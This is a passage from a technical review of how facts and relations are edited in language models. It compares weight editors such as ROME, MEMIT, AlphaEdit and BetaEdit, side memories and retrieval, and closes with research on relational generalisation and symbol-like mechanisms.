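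Baser and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For 1,000 pairs of facts per model, they compared the similarity measured before the edit with how much the unedited fact changed. They measured this change both in the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens and in the log-probability of the original answer.

| Model | Rank correlation with change in all scores | Rank correlation with change in the original answer |
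|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85–0.92 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | 0.86–0.92 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80–0.88 | 0.70–0.80 |

An older predictor compares the gradients for two facts, which show how the error on each fact would change with every weight. It reached only 0.31–0.69 on the same tests.

The facts at risk can largely be identified before an edit, and they are much the same for all five editing methods. Many have no obvious link to the edited fact. In GPT-J, the statement about Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. A check limited to the edited subject and its closest neighbours would miss most of a cluster like this.

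The correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would work in practice. Baser and colleagues chose pairs whose changes ranged from slight to severe, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. A second set of results for Llama 3 gives correlations of only 0.62–0.71 for what appears to be the same comparison. A shift in scores also does not necessarily change the answer. Baser and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, so it does not show that the shared direction causes damage to spread from one fact to the other.

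### Editing many capitals at once

Writing several facts of the same relation should be harder than writing unrelated ones, because their keys overlap more. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases in Llama 3 8B. The unrelated facts were 100 entries from ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, translated into French and Chinese. The related facts all had the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", with 100 in French and 100 in Chinese. MEMIT succeeded on 86% of the unrelated facts, 71% of the related facts in French, 64% of those in Chinese, and only 56% of a mixture of 50 from each language. AlphaEdit showed a similar pattern.

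The comparison supports the overlap account, although the groups also differ in format: ZsRE consists of questions, and the capitals are statements. The mixture's low score is harder to explain by similarity alone, because statements in two languages should resemble each other less than statements in one. Yu and colleagues attribute it to interference in a space of meanings that the languages share. For example, if the same country appears in both languages, its two edits may start from nearly the same internal vector but require different words as answers.

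Their remedy removes what the edits have in common. They first collect 2,000 statements with the same structure but about other facts, and find the four directions along which the model's vectors for these statements vary most. They then compute an edit vector by subtracting the vector for a sentence with the model's current answer from the vector for a sentence with the desired answer. If the columns of $U$ are the four shared directions and $\Delta$ is the edit vector, the corrected vector is

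$$\Delta_{\text{orth}} = \Delta - U U^{\top} \Delta .$$

For instance, if the first component were the only shared direction, the edit vector (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

This correction reached 92% on the set of capitals, and its edits aligned with the shared directions only about a sixth as strongly as MEMIT's. But the method leaves the model's weights frozen and trains small additional networks, which adjust the vectors at the subject's tokens in four layers as the model runs. This result therefore shows that the related facts can coexist in one system, but not that the original weights can hold them all.

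The orthogonal correction also does not explain most of the gain. In a test with 1,000 ZsRE edits, removing it lowered success from 95.5% to 93.3% and success on paraphrases from 92.2% to 88.8%. The correction did not protect other facts, which scored 29.0% with it and 29.2% without it. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the complete method kept 83.1% of neighbouring answers, compared with 88.3% for MEMIT and 67.3% for AlphaEdit.

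### Projecting an update away from stored knowledge

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to keep every update from affecting the old facts, rather than separating the new facts from one another. It collects the keys that a model produces for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and treats these as the knowledge to preserve. If $K_0$ is the matrix whose columns are those keys, the eigenvectors of $K_0 K_0^{\top}$ are the directions along which the keys lie, and each eigenvalue measures how large the keys' components are along that direction. AlphaEdit discards the directions with large eigenvalues and builds a projection matrix $P$ from the rest. It then applies each update $\Delta W$ as $\Delta W P$.

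If no protected key has any component in the remaining directions, then $P K_0 = 0$ and

$$(W + \Delta W P)\,K_0 = W K_0 .$$

Every protected key still returns exactly its old value after any edit. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit had a success rate of 98.9% under the usual lenient scoring, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT.

With the four facts about France and Italy, editing France's capital would be impossible if the other three facts were guaranteed to stay exactly the same. The key for France's capital is a combination of the other three keys, so protecting them means that $P$ turns it into zero and the edit has no effect.

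The same difficulty arises in real models. The 100,000 sampled keys far outnumber the dimensions and generally use all of them to some extent, so no direction is completely free. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. Protected keys still have small components in those directions, which is why the edit works but also why their values change a little. Neighbouring facts were not safe in practice. The neighbourhood score fell from 89.5% to 67.9% after the 2,000 edits, though MEMIT did worse, at 51.6%.

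The guarantee has other limits, even with an exact projection. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that a finite sample of keys can only approximate the knowledge it represents. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes the guarantee as local to one snapshot and not established for long series of edits or other architectures. Protecting other facts about the edited subject is a particular problem. When the key for "France" is the same whichever relation follows, including it in the sample blocks the edit, but omitting it leaves France's language and currency unprotected.

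The equation also applies only to the output of one matrix. When a text mentions France after the edit, the changed vector continues into the later layers, where attention can pass it on to other parts of the text. The projection does not limit its effects there.

The projection is probably not what makes AlphaEdit work. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3 8B it removed only a few dozen directions, so it left most updates almost unchanged. In most of the settings tested, switching it off made little difference to whether edits succeeded, carried over to paraphrases or left neighbouring facts intact. The term that mattered was a simpler one that penalises large changes to the weights.

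Yang and colleagues then made the projection stricter. The edits damaged neighbouring facts less, but success and paraphrase scores fell sharply because the removed directions also carried information that the edits needed. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same trade-off, noting that projection weakens an edit most when the edit's key lies largely in directions that existing keys occupy.

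Yang and colleagues propose FisherEdit, which penalises changes to each weight according to how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. In Llama 3, it matched AlphaEdit's success rate, raised the neighbourhood score from 73.3% to 75.7%, and did slightly better on paraphrases. The trade-off they found when tightening AlphaEdit's projection is therefore not a hard limit, though FisherEdit improved on it only modestly.

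### Thousands of edits in a row

Small errors accumulate over many edits. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured how far the outputs for protected keys moved over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3. Under AlphaEdit the error kept growing, and it often exceeded the error under MEMIT, which does not guarantee perfect preservation. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why even small errors matter. Some directions in a model's internal vectors normally carry very weak signals, so a slight change to the weights can be large compared with the signal there.

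Earlier edits also need protection from later ones. AlphaEdit computes its projection once, from the original model, and protects the edits made after that only with a penalty. *EvoEdit* (2025) finds that this penalty grows with the number of edits and leaves less and less freedom for new ones. Its method updates the projection as edits accumulate.

BetaEdit restores the explicit penalty on changing protected knowledge, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary, and adds the keys of past edits to the projection after every 1,000 edits. Liu and colleagues made CounterFact edits one at a time, which is a harsher test than making them in batches. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. The table shows the percentage of successful edits. All three methods included a term to protect earlier edits.

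| Model and number of edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 300 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-J, 300 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

A score of zero means the model no longer works. The results at 300 edits showed no sign of the collapse, and the ranking of MEMIT and AlphaEdit depended on the model, so a short test on one model is a poor guide to how a method will perform after more edits or on other models.

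Llama 3 remained usable after 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, scoring 57.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, only slightly below its 59.0 after 5,000. But its accuracy on CounterFact's neighbouring facts fell to less than half its level before any edits, from 21.8% to 10.2%. Both figures are low because the right answer had to rank first. On ZsRE, the corresponding score did not fall.

BetaEdit also depends on the edits having different subjects. Liu and colleagues prove that protecting earlier edits keeps the total change to the weights smaller, but their proof assumes that the edits do not conflict. Several edits to one subject can break that assumption, as can edits at a token that many prompts share. When the researchers attached each edit to the last token of the prompt, often a word such as "is", the success rate on Llama 3 was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000, even with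 earlier edits protected. The same kind of edit still worked 95.6% of the time after 2,000 edits when attached to the subject.

### Changes that locality prompts miss

Neighbourhood scores cover a fixed list of questions, so they can miss other knowledge that an edit disturbs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, generate test cases without writing questions, by converting CounterFact prompts into vectors and adding random noise to the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. They feed 6,000 of these altered prompts to the model before and after editing and compare the final internal vectors. A score of 100 means that these vectors did not change.

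After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit had success rates of 98.6–99.6% on three models, but its stability scores were 67.7 in GPT-2 XL, 83.3 in Llama 3 and 87.1 in GPT-J. In Llama 3, AlphaEdit kept more neighbouring answers than MEMIT (77.2% against 70.1%). Its stability score was no better than MEMIT's 83.7, however, so protecting the answers on the list had not made the surrounding representations more stable.

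Some of this instability is harmless, because a noisy version of an edited prompt resembles a paraphrase, and an edit that works for paraphrases should change the model's response to it. The noisy vectors also may not correspond to any text a user could type. A second measure avoids this problem by using 5,000 ordinary prompts that relate to the original facts but have no single right answer. AlphaEdit scored 75.6, 74.0 and 83.4 on this measure, so the vectors for real text had shifted as well, although the test cannot distinguish wanted shifts from unwanted ones.

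Liu and colleagues also built a correction that penalises changes to the model's predictions on noisy prompts. Adding it to AlphaEdit raised Llama 3's first stability score by only about one point. In a separate test, making the penalty ten times stronger raised the neighbourhood score from 78.3% to 80.5% but lowered success from 99.3% to 98.1% and the paraphrase score from 90.4% to 89.4%. These declines are small, but they are similar in kind to those caused by a stricter projection.

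### Crude methods or shared structure

Some of this damage plainly comes from crude methods. The clearest evidence comes from corrections in the ring network. A correction brings the network closer to the ring it has learned, so shared structure should not make the edit harmful. But ROME lowered an unrelated ring's score by 22 points, while PMET lowered it by two. The collapse after thousands of edits also looks avoidable, since BetaEdit postponed it with better bookkeeping. FisherEdit is weaker evidence that crude methods are at fault, because it improved only slightly on AlphaEdit's trade-off.

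False answers in the ring network, however, contradict the ring, because no ring can place an entity both next to its old neighbour and two places away from it. The network must distort the ring or store an exception, and its few dimensions leave little room for exceptions. Even PMET lost 43 points at distance two. Contradiction alone is not enough to cause such losses, because false answers at distance one also contradict the ring but cause a loss of only a point or two.

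The same ring let the network answer questions that were not in its training data. When ROME wrote a false answer at distance two, average recall fell from 97% to about 30%, and accuracy on chained questions fell from 87% to about 14%. Nishi and colleagues attribute this fragility to the entangled, compressed way networks store facts. CLaRE's results fit that explanation, since measurements made before any edit predicted the disturbance caused by five different editing methods. The explanation also fits the finding that edits weaken under a stricter projection.

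On this evidence, better methods can probably prevent general collapse and make isolated corrections easy, but they seem less able to protect knowledge that shares a direction with the edit. This limit matters most when changing a relation rather than a fact. An edit that redefines "capital" has to act on what all the capitals have in common. The orthogonal correction removes that shared part, and projection is meant to leave it unchanged.

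Training networks of increasing width on Nishi and colleagues' rings could help settle how much of the remaining damage is unavoidable. Researchers could compare how well each network infers untrained facts and tolerates false ones. If wider networks tolerated false answers at distance two and still made the inferences, the damage would come mainly from limited capacity. If they tolerated those answers only when they lost the ability to make the inferences, the damage would be a consequence of generalisation.

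## Keeping relations in the prompt or in an outside record

Weight edits have side effects because facts share weights. An engineer can avoid these by storing the relation outside the weights, as text, a table or a graph that the model reads when it needs the fact. Changing the capital of France from Paris to Lyon then takes one edit to an entry, and so does changing it back. But the model still has to find the entry, use it instead of the answer stored in its weights, and work out what follows from it.

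### Supplying facts in the prompt

The simplest method is to state the changed fact in the prompt before the question, for example "The capital of France is Lyon." With thousands of changed facts, the system needs a way to select which ones to include. In retrieval-augmented generation, a small separate network converts every stored passage into a vector in advance. When a question arrives, the network converts it into a vector too, and the system copies the passages with the most similar vectors into the prompt. The language model then answers as usual. The editing method IKE adds worked examples in which the right answer comes from a newly stated fact rather than the model's weights.

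Models often make better use of a fact in the prompt than of one learned in training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented material or put all or much of the same material in the prompt. Then they checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than several wrong ones.

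When facts about the fictional celebrities from the original reversal-curse study were in the prompt, the model reversed them almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names offered. This was because it always favoured names it had been trained to produce, and the right names were not among them. The prompt's advantage was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

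Putting relations in the prompt also helped with simple inferences. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. The model drew some of these conclusions correctly after fine-tuning on the statements, and many more when the statements were in the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues' largest test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Here the fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the reversed ones, as in the ring network, but putting the articles in the prompt still worked better. Neither method worked well when the only fact the articles gave about a category was its parent category. For the largest sets of material, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because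 longer prompts caused interference. So moving facts out of the weights doesn't entirely stop them from interfering with each other.

*Latent learning* (2025) applies the same idea to retrieval. If a retrieval system puts the training sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" back in the prompt, the model can say who taught Aristotle by reading that sentence. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports a similar gap between retrieval and training for an agent in a simulated environment. Retrieving past experience into the prompt nearly tripled the agent's success rate without changing its weights, while training the weights on that experience left the success rate near its starting level.

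### What training can recover

Adding inferences to the fine-tuning data can remove the prompt's advantage over fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences while the documents were in its prompt, then added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often did better than a model given the documents in its prompt.

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues used a related method for editing in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026). They wrote each new fact into a short news story and generated questions that needed the fact as an intermediate step. One copy of the model answered with the story in its prompt, and a second copy learned to give the same answers without it. On multi-hop questions from MQuAKE, Llama 3.1 70B then scored 84.8% without writing out its reasoning. It scored 52.6% when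 the training questions asked for the new facts directly, and 29.2% after AlphaEdit. The trained model also did better on most measures than RippleCoT, a method that retrieves changed facts and adds them to the prompt with worked examples.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect both results. If the prompt has room for all the examples and the model retains them, fine-tuning can add only what the model fails to extract from the prompt. The proof assumes independent examples of a single task, so it applies only loosely to a set of related facts. But it suggests that where fine-tuning did better, the model had the facts in its prompt and did not infer everything that followed from them.

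### Editors that store changes beside the model

Some editing methods leave the original model unchanged and store the changes in an added component. SERAC, from 2022, trains a classifier to detect whether a stored edit applies to a question. If one does, a second model answers; otherwise, the original model does. GRACE keeps a list of keys and values at one layer and substitutes a stored value when the layer's activation is close enough to a key. WISE, from 2024, adds a trainable side memory to the frozen main memory, and a router selects which one to use.

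Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, built on GRACE's design. Their editor handles a question in five steps:

1. It takes the vectors for the last part of the question at one layer and combines them into a single query.
2. It scales the query to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. It moves the query slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles.
4. It finds the closest key and checks whether the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.
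5. If so, it adds that key's stored value to the layer's output. If not, it changes nothing.

The third step is meant to catch paraphrases. If $K$ is the matrix whose rows are the stored keys, the editor computes

$$q_{\text{new}} = \operatorname{norm}\big(\operatorname{softmax}(\beta\, qK^{\top})\,K\big), \qquad q \leftarrow \operatorname{norm}\big((1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\, q_{\text{new}}\big),$$

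where norm scales a vector to length 1, β sets how strongly the closest key dominates, and γ sets how far the query moves. Suppose two keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query is (0.8, 0.6), β is 10 and γ is 0.5. One step raises the query's similarity to the first key from 0.80 to 0.93, which could take it over the threshold. Fang, Xie and Ran use a single step because many steps would eventually pull unrelated questions towards stored edits too.

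After 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B on the ZsRE questions, the new editor succeeded on 99% of the edited questions and 93% of paraphrases, and left 99% of unrelated answers unchanged. GRACE did as well on edited questions and unrelated answers but succeeded on only 5% of paraphrases. All three of the new editor's scores stayed above 89% after 50,000 edits. ZsRE is a favourable test, though, because its unrelated questions are easy to tell apart from the edited ones.

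The harder case is a question about the edited subject but a different relation. Singh (2026) tested this in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, using 100 edits from Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits collection. Singh's editor, INLAY, stores each edit as a table row containing a vector for the question and the text of the answer. When a question matches a row, INLAY raises the scores of the answer's tokens as the model produces its output. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions whose answers should follow from the edit, and to questions about the same subject whose answers should not change.

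| Method | GPT-J: should follow | GPT-J: should not change | Qwen2.5-7B: should follow | Qwen2.5-7B: should not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.6 | 17.0 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| Retrieval into the prompt | 45.7 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| WISE | 47.7 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 32.5 |
| INLAY | 31.3 | 5.1 | 34.6 | 17.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.0 | 8.2 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| ROME | 16.6 | 6.3 | 16.5 | 10.7 |

Retrieval gave the best balance on both models, but it still missed more than half of the consequences. INLAY leaves the weights untouched, yet it lowered the scores for facts that should not change. Evidently, keys still overlapped, but in the router instead of the weights. INLAY's row for France's capital matched other questions about France, much as ROME's key for "France" served every relation.

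Retrieval is also less precise in other tests. On CounterFact, it preserved only 46% of neighbouring answers in GPT-J and 41% in Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps because the system added an edited fact to the prompt even when the question was about a different subject.

The usual benchmarks hide this weakness. Singh took 1,689 questions from three of them and tried every action INLAY could take, including ignoring the stored edits. Ignoring them was never the only right choice, because every question asked about an edited fact. A perfect router therefore scored the same as a rule that always used the edit. After Singh deleted the relevant edit for about half the questions, ignoring the remaining edits became the only right choice for 52 questions.

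Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, blur the line between a side memory and a weight edit. They add two vectors per edit inside one layer, an address $v_i$ and a write direction $u_i$. For an input $h$, the layer returns

$$Wh + \sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i,$$

where the gate $g_i$ opens only if $h$ points closely enough along $v_i$. The original matrix $W$ stays frozen and each edit has its own slot, as in a side memory. But the slots are weights, no outside router chooses between them, and nobody can read a fact off them as they could from a table.

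Li, Xu and Xu trained the addresses to ignore questions about the same subject but a different relation. Across three models and three benchmarks, 98–100% of answers outside the edits' scope stayed the same, but only 22–47% of rephrased questions got the new answer. In one edited model, the gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original wording and 0.06 for rephrasings. These gates are too narrow, whereas INLAY's matching is too broad, so deciding which questions an edit covers remains difficult wherever the edit is stored.

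### Models trained to look facts up

In all these designs, the record competes with facts that the model has already memorised. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the model from memorising such facts. From the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio", a model can usefully learn that people are born at a certain time and place. The date and town apply only to Napoleon, so a database can hold them.

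Zhao and colleagues had a language model mark up a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. It inserted a lookup such as (Napoleon, birth date) before each specific fact and copied the fact into a database, producing 54.6 million triples. They then trained new models to predict all of the marked-up text except the values that the database would return. The models therefore learned when to write a lookup and what to look up, but were not directly trained to produce the values. When a trained model writes a lookup, the system inserts the value from the closest match in the database, and the model continues writing.

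The table shows accuracy results for a model with 382 million parameters, measured with FactScore and T-REx. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx is a set of sentences, each with a missing fact.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the same text | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Trained to look facts up | 31.9 | 58.1 |
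| Same model with the database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |

On FactScore, the lookup model came close to Llama 2 7B, which scored 34.0 with about 18 times as many parameters. Switching off the database removed the whole gain, so the gain came from the database. But the model could still complete 38.5% of the T-REx sentences without it. Some facts had entered the weights or were easy to guess from the sentence, and the model could still produce these after their database entries were deleted.

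Deletion worked well in a test with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues adapted a larger model to use lookups, then removed the entries for 5% of the material. The model lost those facts without losing others, whereas methods that remove facts by further training tended to damage related knowledge.

The main experiments used small models and facts that fit into triples. The lookups also run in one direction, although a database can search just as easily in both, because the models learned to supply an entity and a relation and receive a value. They can look up the capital of France, but they have no query for the country whose capital is Lyon unless the database also has an entry for Lyon that names the country. *KARLA* (2026) adapts the approach for users who already have a knowledge base and want a language model to answer from it.

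### When the record and the weights disagree

A changed entry is useful only if the model follows it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. In the first condition, each question came after a one-sentence document that confidently stated a wrong answer. In the second, the model first answered without the document and then saw it described as a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and not the document. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the document's answer.

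| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

These figures are encouraging for editing by prompt, but they overstate how often a document overrides a correct answer. Without any document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was no correct answer to override. The models also switched less often when the fact was well known. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the document's for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the best known. A fact as well known as the capital of France would therefore probably be harder to override than an obscure one.

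Earlier studies disagreed widely about how often models follow a document in the prompt. One from 2021 found that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, and one from 2024 found that they followed it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how the researchers made the documents. The 2021 study replaced one name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fit the original name, whereas the 2024 study used newly written text. If this explanation is right, an engineer who changes "Paris" to "Lyon" in an article should also change the sentences about the Louvre and the Seine.

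No simple switch inside the model seems to control whether it follows the prompt or its stored knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that attention heads that favour the prompt in one case can favour stored knowledge when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. A model that readily follows its record is also easy to mislead, because anyone who can write to the record can change the model's answers.

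### Missed entries, long chains and costs

If retrieval misses the entry about Lyon, the model answers from its weights, which still contain Paris, and the user sees no sign of the error. The model can still answer wrongly when retrieval finds the entry. When Singh stored edits as ordinary prose, retrieval found the right passage 98.6% of the time, but GPT-J gave the right answer 87.1% of the time.

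Questions that need several facts give the system more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of four succeeds about 66% of the time. The system must also determine which steps the record covers. Singh first had INLAY look up every step of the MQuAKE questions in its table of edits, and it got 5% of them right, compared with 22.5% for a single attempt at the whole question. Most of the chains contained only one edited fact, so the search found nothing for the other steps and stopped. Letting the model answer those steps from its weights raised the score to 47.5%.

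A record can also contradict itself. If one entry gives Paris as the capital of France and another gives the Seine as the river through the French capital, changing the first to Lyon leaves the second wrong. Someone has to either correct every consequence that the record states separately or store only the basic facts and rely on the model to derive the rest.

Reading relations from the prompt takes computation on every question. Gao and colleagues report that RippleCoT used an average of 775 input and 369 output tokens per question, compared with 32 and 287 for their trained model. Training takes more computation at first, but the difference shrinks with each question. Side memories also grow with the number of edits. *LadderEdit* (2026) saves space by compressing stored edits, and finds that keeping a rough version of every edit is more useful than keeping exact copies of a few.

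### The skill of using a record

Anyone can read and change an entry in a table, but the model's ability to find the entry, understand it and reason from it is in its weights. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability in ten leading models of the time. Experts wrote 500 long documents containing new material, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an unfamiliar product, and 1,899 tasks that depended on them. The prompt contained everything a model needed. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They often failed because they ignored parts of the document. Newer models may do much better, but the results show that a complete record does not guarantee a correct answer.

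The skill of retrieving facts can be trained separately from the facts themselves. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a little practice with a new way of asking improved a model's recall of facts it had never seen asked about that way. The experiment tested facts stored in weights, but lookup models also need a skill that carries over between facts, because they use one learned way of writing queries for millions of entries.

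An engineer can change the relations in an outside record without changing the model's weights. In a database, a single command could replace every country's capital with its largest city. A model that looks up capitals there would then name Sydney as Australia's capital. But its weights would still contain what it had learned about capitals in general, such as that they are usually the seat of government, so it might also place the Australian parliament in Sydney.

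## Carrying relational knowledge to new items, relations, domains and networks

Relational knowledge that a network has learned is harder to transfer than a list of countries and their capitals, which an engineer can copy into another system in seconds. The difficulty depends on what is new. A network may recognise a familiar relation between new items but still be slow to learn a new relation between familiar items. The table separates four kinds of transfer by what each requires.

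| What is new | Example | What the representation has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| The items | Judging whether two unfamiliar shapes are the same | A relation that works without stored facts about those items |
| The relation | Learning what makes people want things, having learned what things are used for | Item vectors that a further relation can use, and a place to put that relation |
| The domain | Playing Pong after learning Breakout | Roles that correspond even though the items and the relations both differ |
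| The network | Moving an edit from one language model to another | A translation between two unrelated sets of coordinates |

### New items

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 1999 and 2001 that standard neural networks cannot learn even the simplest relation, sameness, in a way that extends to new items. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) showed that this holds for networks with a certain kind of input, but not for all networks.

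Many early networks gave each item its own input unit, which was on for that item and off for all others. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it, so if an item never appears in training, its unit's weights keep their random starting values and the network's response to that item is arbitrary. The problem goes away when each item is represented by a vector of many non-zero numbers, as in language models, because every item then uses every input weight.

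Given two such vectors, $a$ and $b$, a network can test for sameness by subtraction. Some hidden units keep the positive part of $a_i - b_i$, others keep the positive part of $b_i - a_i$, and the output adds them up:

$$\sum_i \big[\max(0,\,a_i-b_i)+\max(0,\,b_i-a_i)\big]=\sum_i |a_i-b_i| .$$

The total is zero only if the vectors are identical. The weights are all 1, −1 or 0 and contain no information about any particular item. Geiger and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds a solution that works as well. They trained a network with one hidden layer on pairs of random vectors and tested it on vectors that were not in the training data. The network needed more than 1,000 examples to become almost perfect. This result came from the best of many training settings, so it doesn't show how well such a network usually learns.

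Geiger and colleagues also tested a higher-level form of sameness, in which the network had to classify two pairs as alike if both were "same" or both were "different". A network trained on this task from scratch needed more than 20,000 examples. The researchers then took the network they had already trained on simple sameness and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. It did better than chance with no examples of the new task, and was almost perfect within 2,000. One relation was taking another's output as its argument, which is one mark of an explicit relation. But the researchers had connected the three copies by hand, so the network did not learn for itself that the relation could be used this way.

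Stories are harder because the network has to keep track of who did what. In *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019) trained two networks, a 1992 model of text comprehension and a translation network with attention, on at least half a million stories each. The stories were generated from five scripts. In the restaurant script, for example, two people go to a restaurant, one orders, one pays, and so on. When asked about an event, the network had to reproduce the sentence that described it. Puebla and colleagues then changed the statistics of the stories in three ways while keeping the relations intact.

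The first test put characters in the restaurant who had appeared only in other kinds of story. The 1992 model replaced them with the usual diners, while the attention network did as well as on ordinary stories. The second test broke a rule that had held throughout training, that expensive restaurants are far away and cheap ones nearby. Both networks did badly, and the attention network did worse. Even when a story stated that an expensive restaurant was nearby, the network tended to answer that it was far away. The third test shuffled the sentences, which hurt both networks, but the attention network more.

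Puebla and colleagues conclude that neither network binds fillers to roles. That may be right, but the restaurant result has another possible cause. During training, a network could infer the answer from the price just as accurately as from the sentence about distance, so it may not have learned to use the sentence.

### Symbol-like mechanisms in language models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for something like roles and fillers inside Llama 3 70B. They gave it two examples of a pattern made from arbitrary tokens and asked it to complete a third. For the pattern ABA, the examples might be "dog cup dog" and "sun key sun", and the model should complete "tea map" with "tea". After ABB examples, the correct answer would be "map". Llama was right 95% of the time.

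According to Yang and colleagues, the model gets there in three steps:

1. In early layers, some attention heads at the third word of each example look back to the word that matches it. They pass on where the match was but not what the word was, so the result amounts to "this is an A".
2. In middle layers, other heads use these labels to predict that the next word should be an A as well.
3. In later layers, further heads find the word that fills the A role in the unfinished example and output it.

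Yang and colleagues' main evidence comes from pairs of prompts such as "dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog", where the third word is the same but is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. Copying the relevant heads' activations from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer that fits the source prompt's pattern, so the activations carry the word's role and not just the word. They also compared the heads' outputs across prompts and found that outputs from the first two steps were similar whenever the role was the same, even if the word was different.

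For this task, that comes close to what Doumas and colleagues require of a binding. The same label works for any word, any word can take either label, and the word can still be retrieved at the end. The task is narrow, though, because its only relation is sameness, which the heads can compute by comparing two vectors.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern and varied the training data. In the version most like Puebla's restaurants, half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then succeed by identifying which half the third word came from, without comparing any words.

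To test for a role state, Li and Webb averaged the network's activations at the third word separately for many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They subtracted one average from a new prompt's activations, added the other, and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other pattern requires.

| What they varied | Flips with the least varied data | Flips with the most varied data |
|---|---|---|
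| Number of examples (200 or at least 100,000) | near 0% | 100% |
| Words tied to one role (all or none) | near 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary (50 words or at least 500) | 0% | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words (2 or 10) | 5% | 95% |

The networks with words tied to one role still answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly. Li and Webb then swapped the roles of the A and B words. Networks trained on fully tied words failed this test when the vocabulary had 100 words, but networks with larger vocabularies passed regardless of how many words had been tied, presumably because learning a role for each of thousands of words is harder than learning to compare them.

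Architecture mattered much less. A plain network without attention flipped 100% of the time in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to train. Li and Webb do not know how it implements the roles. They found a similar dependence on varied data in a second task, where the network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall".

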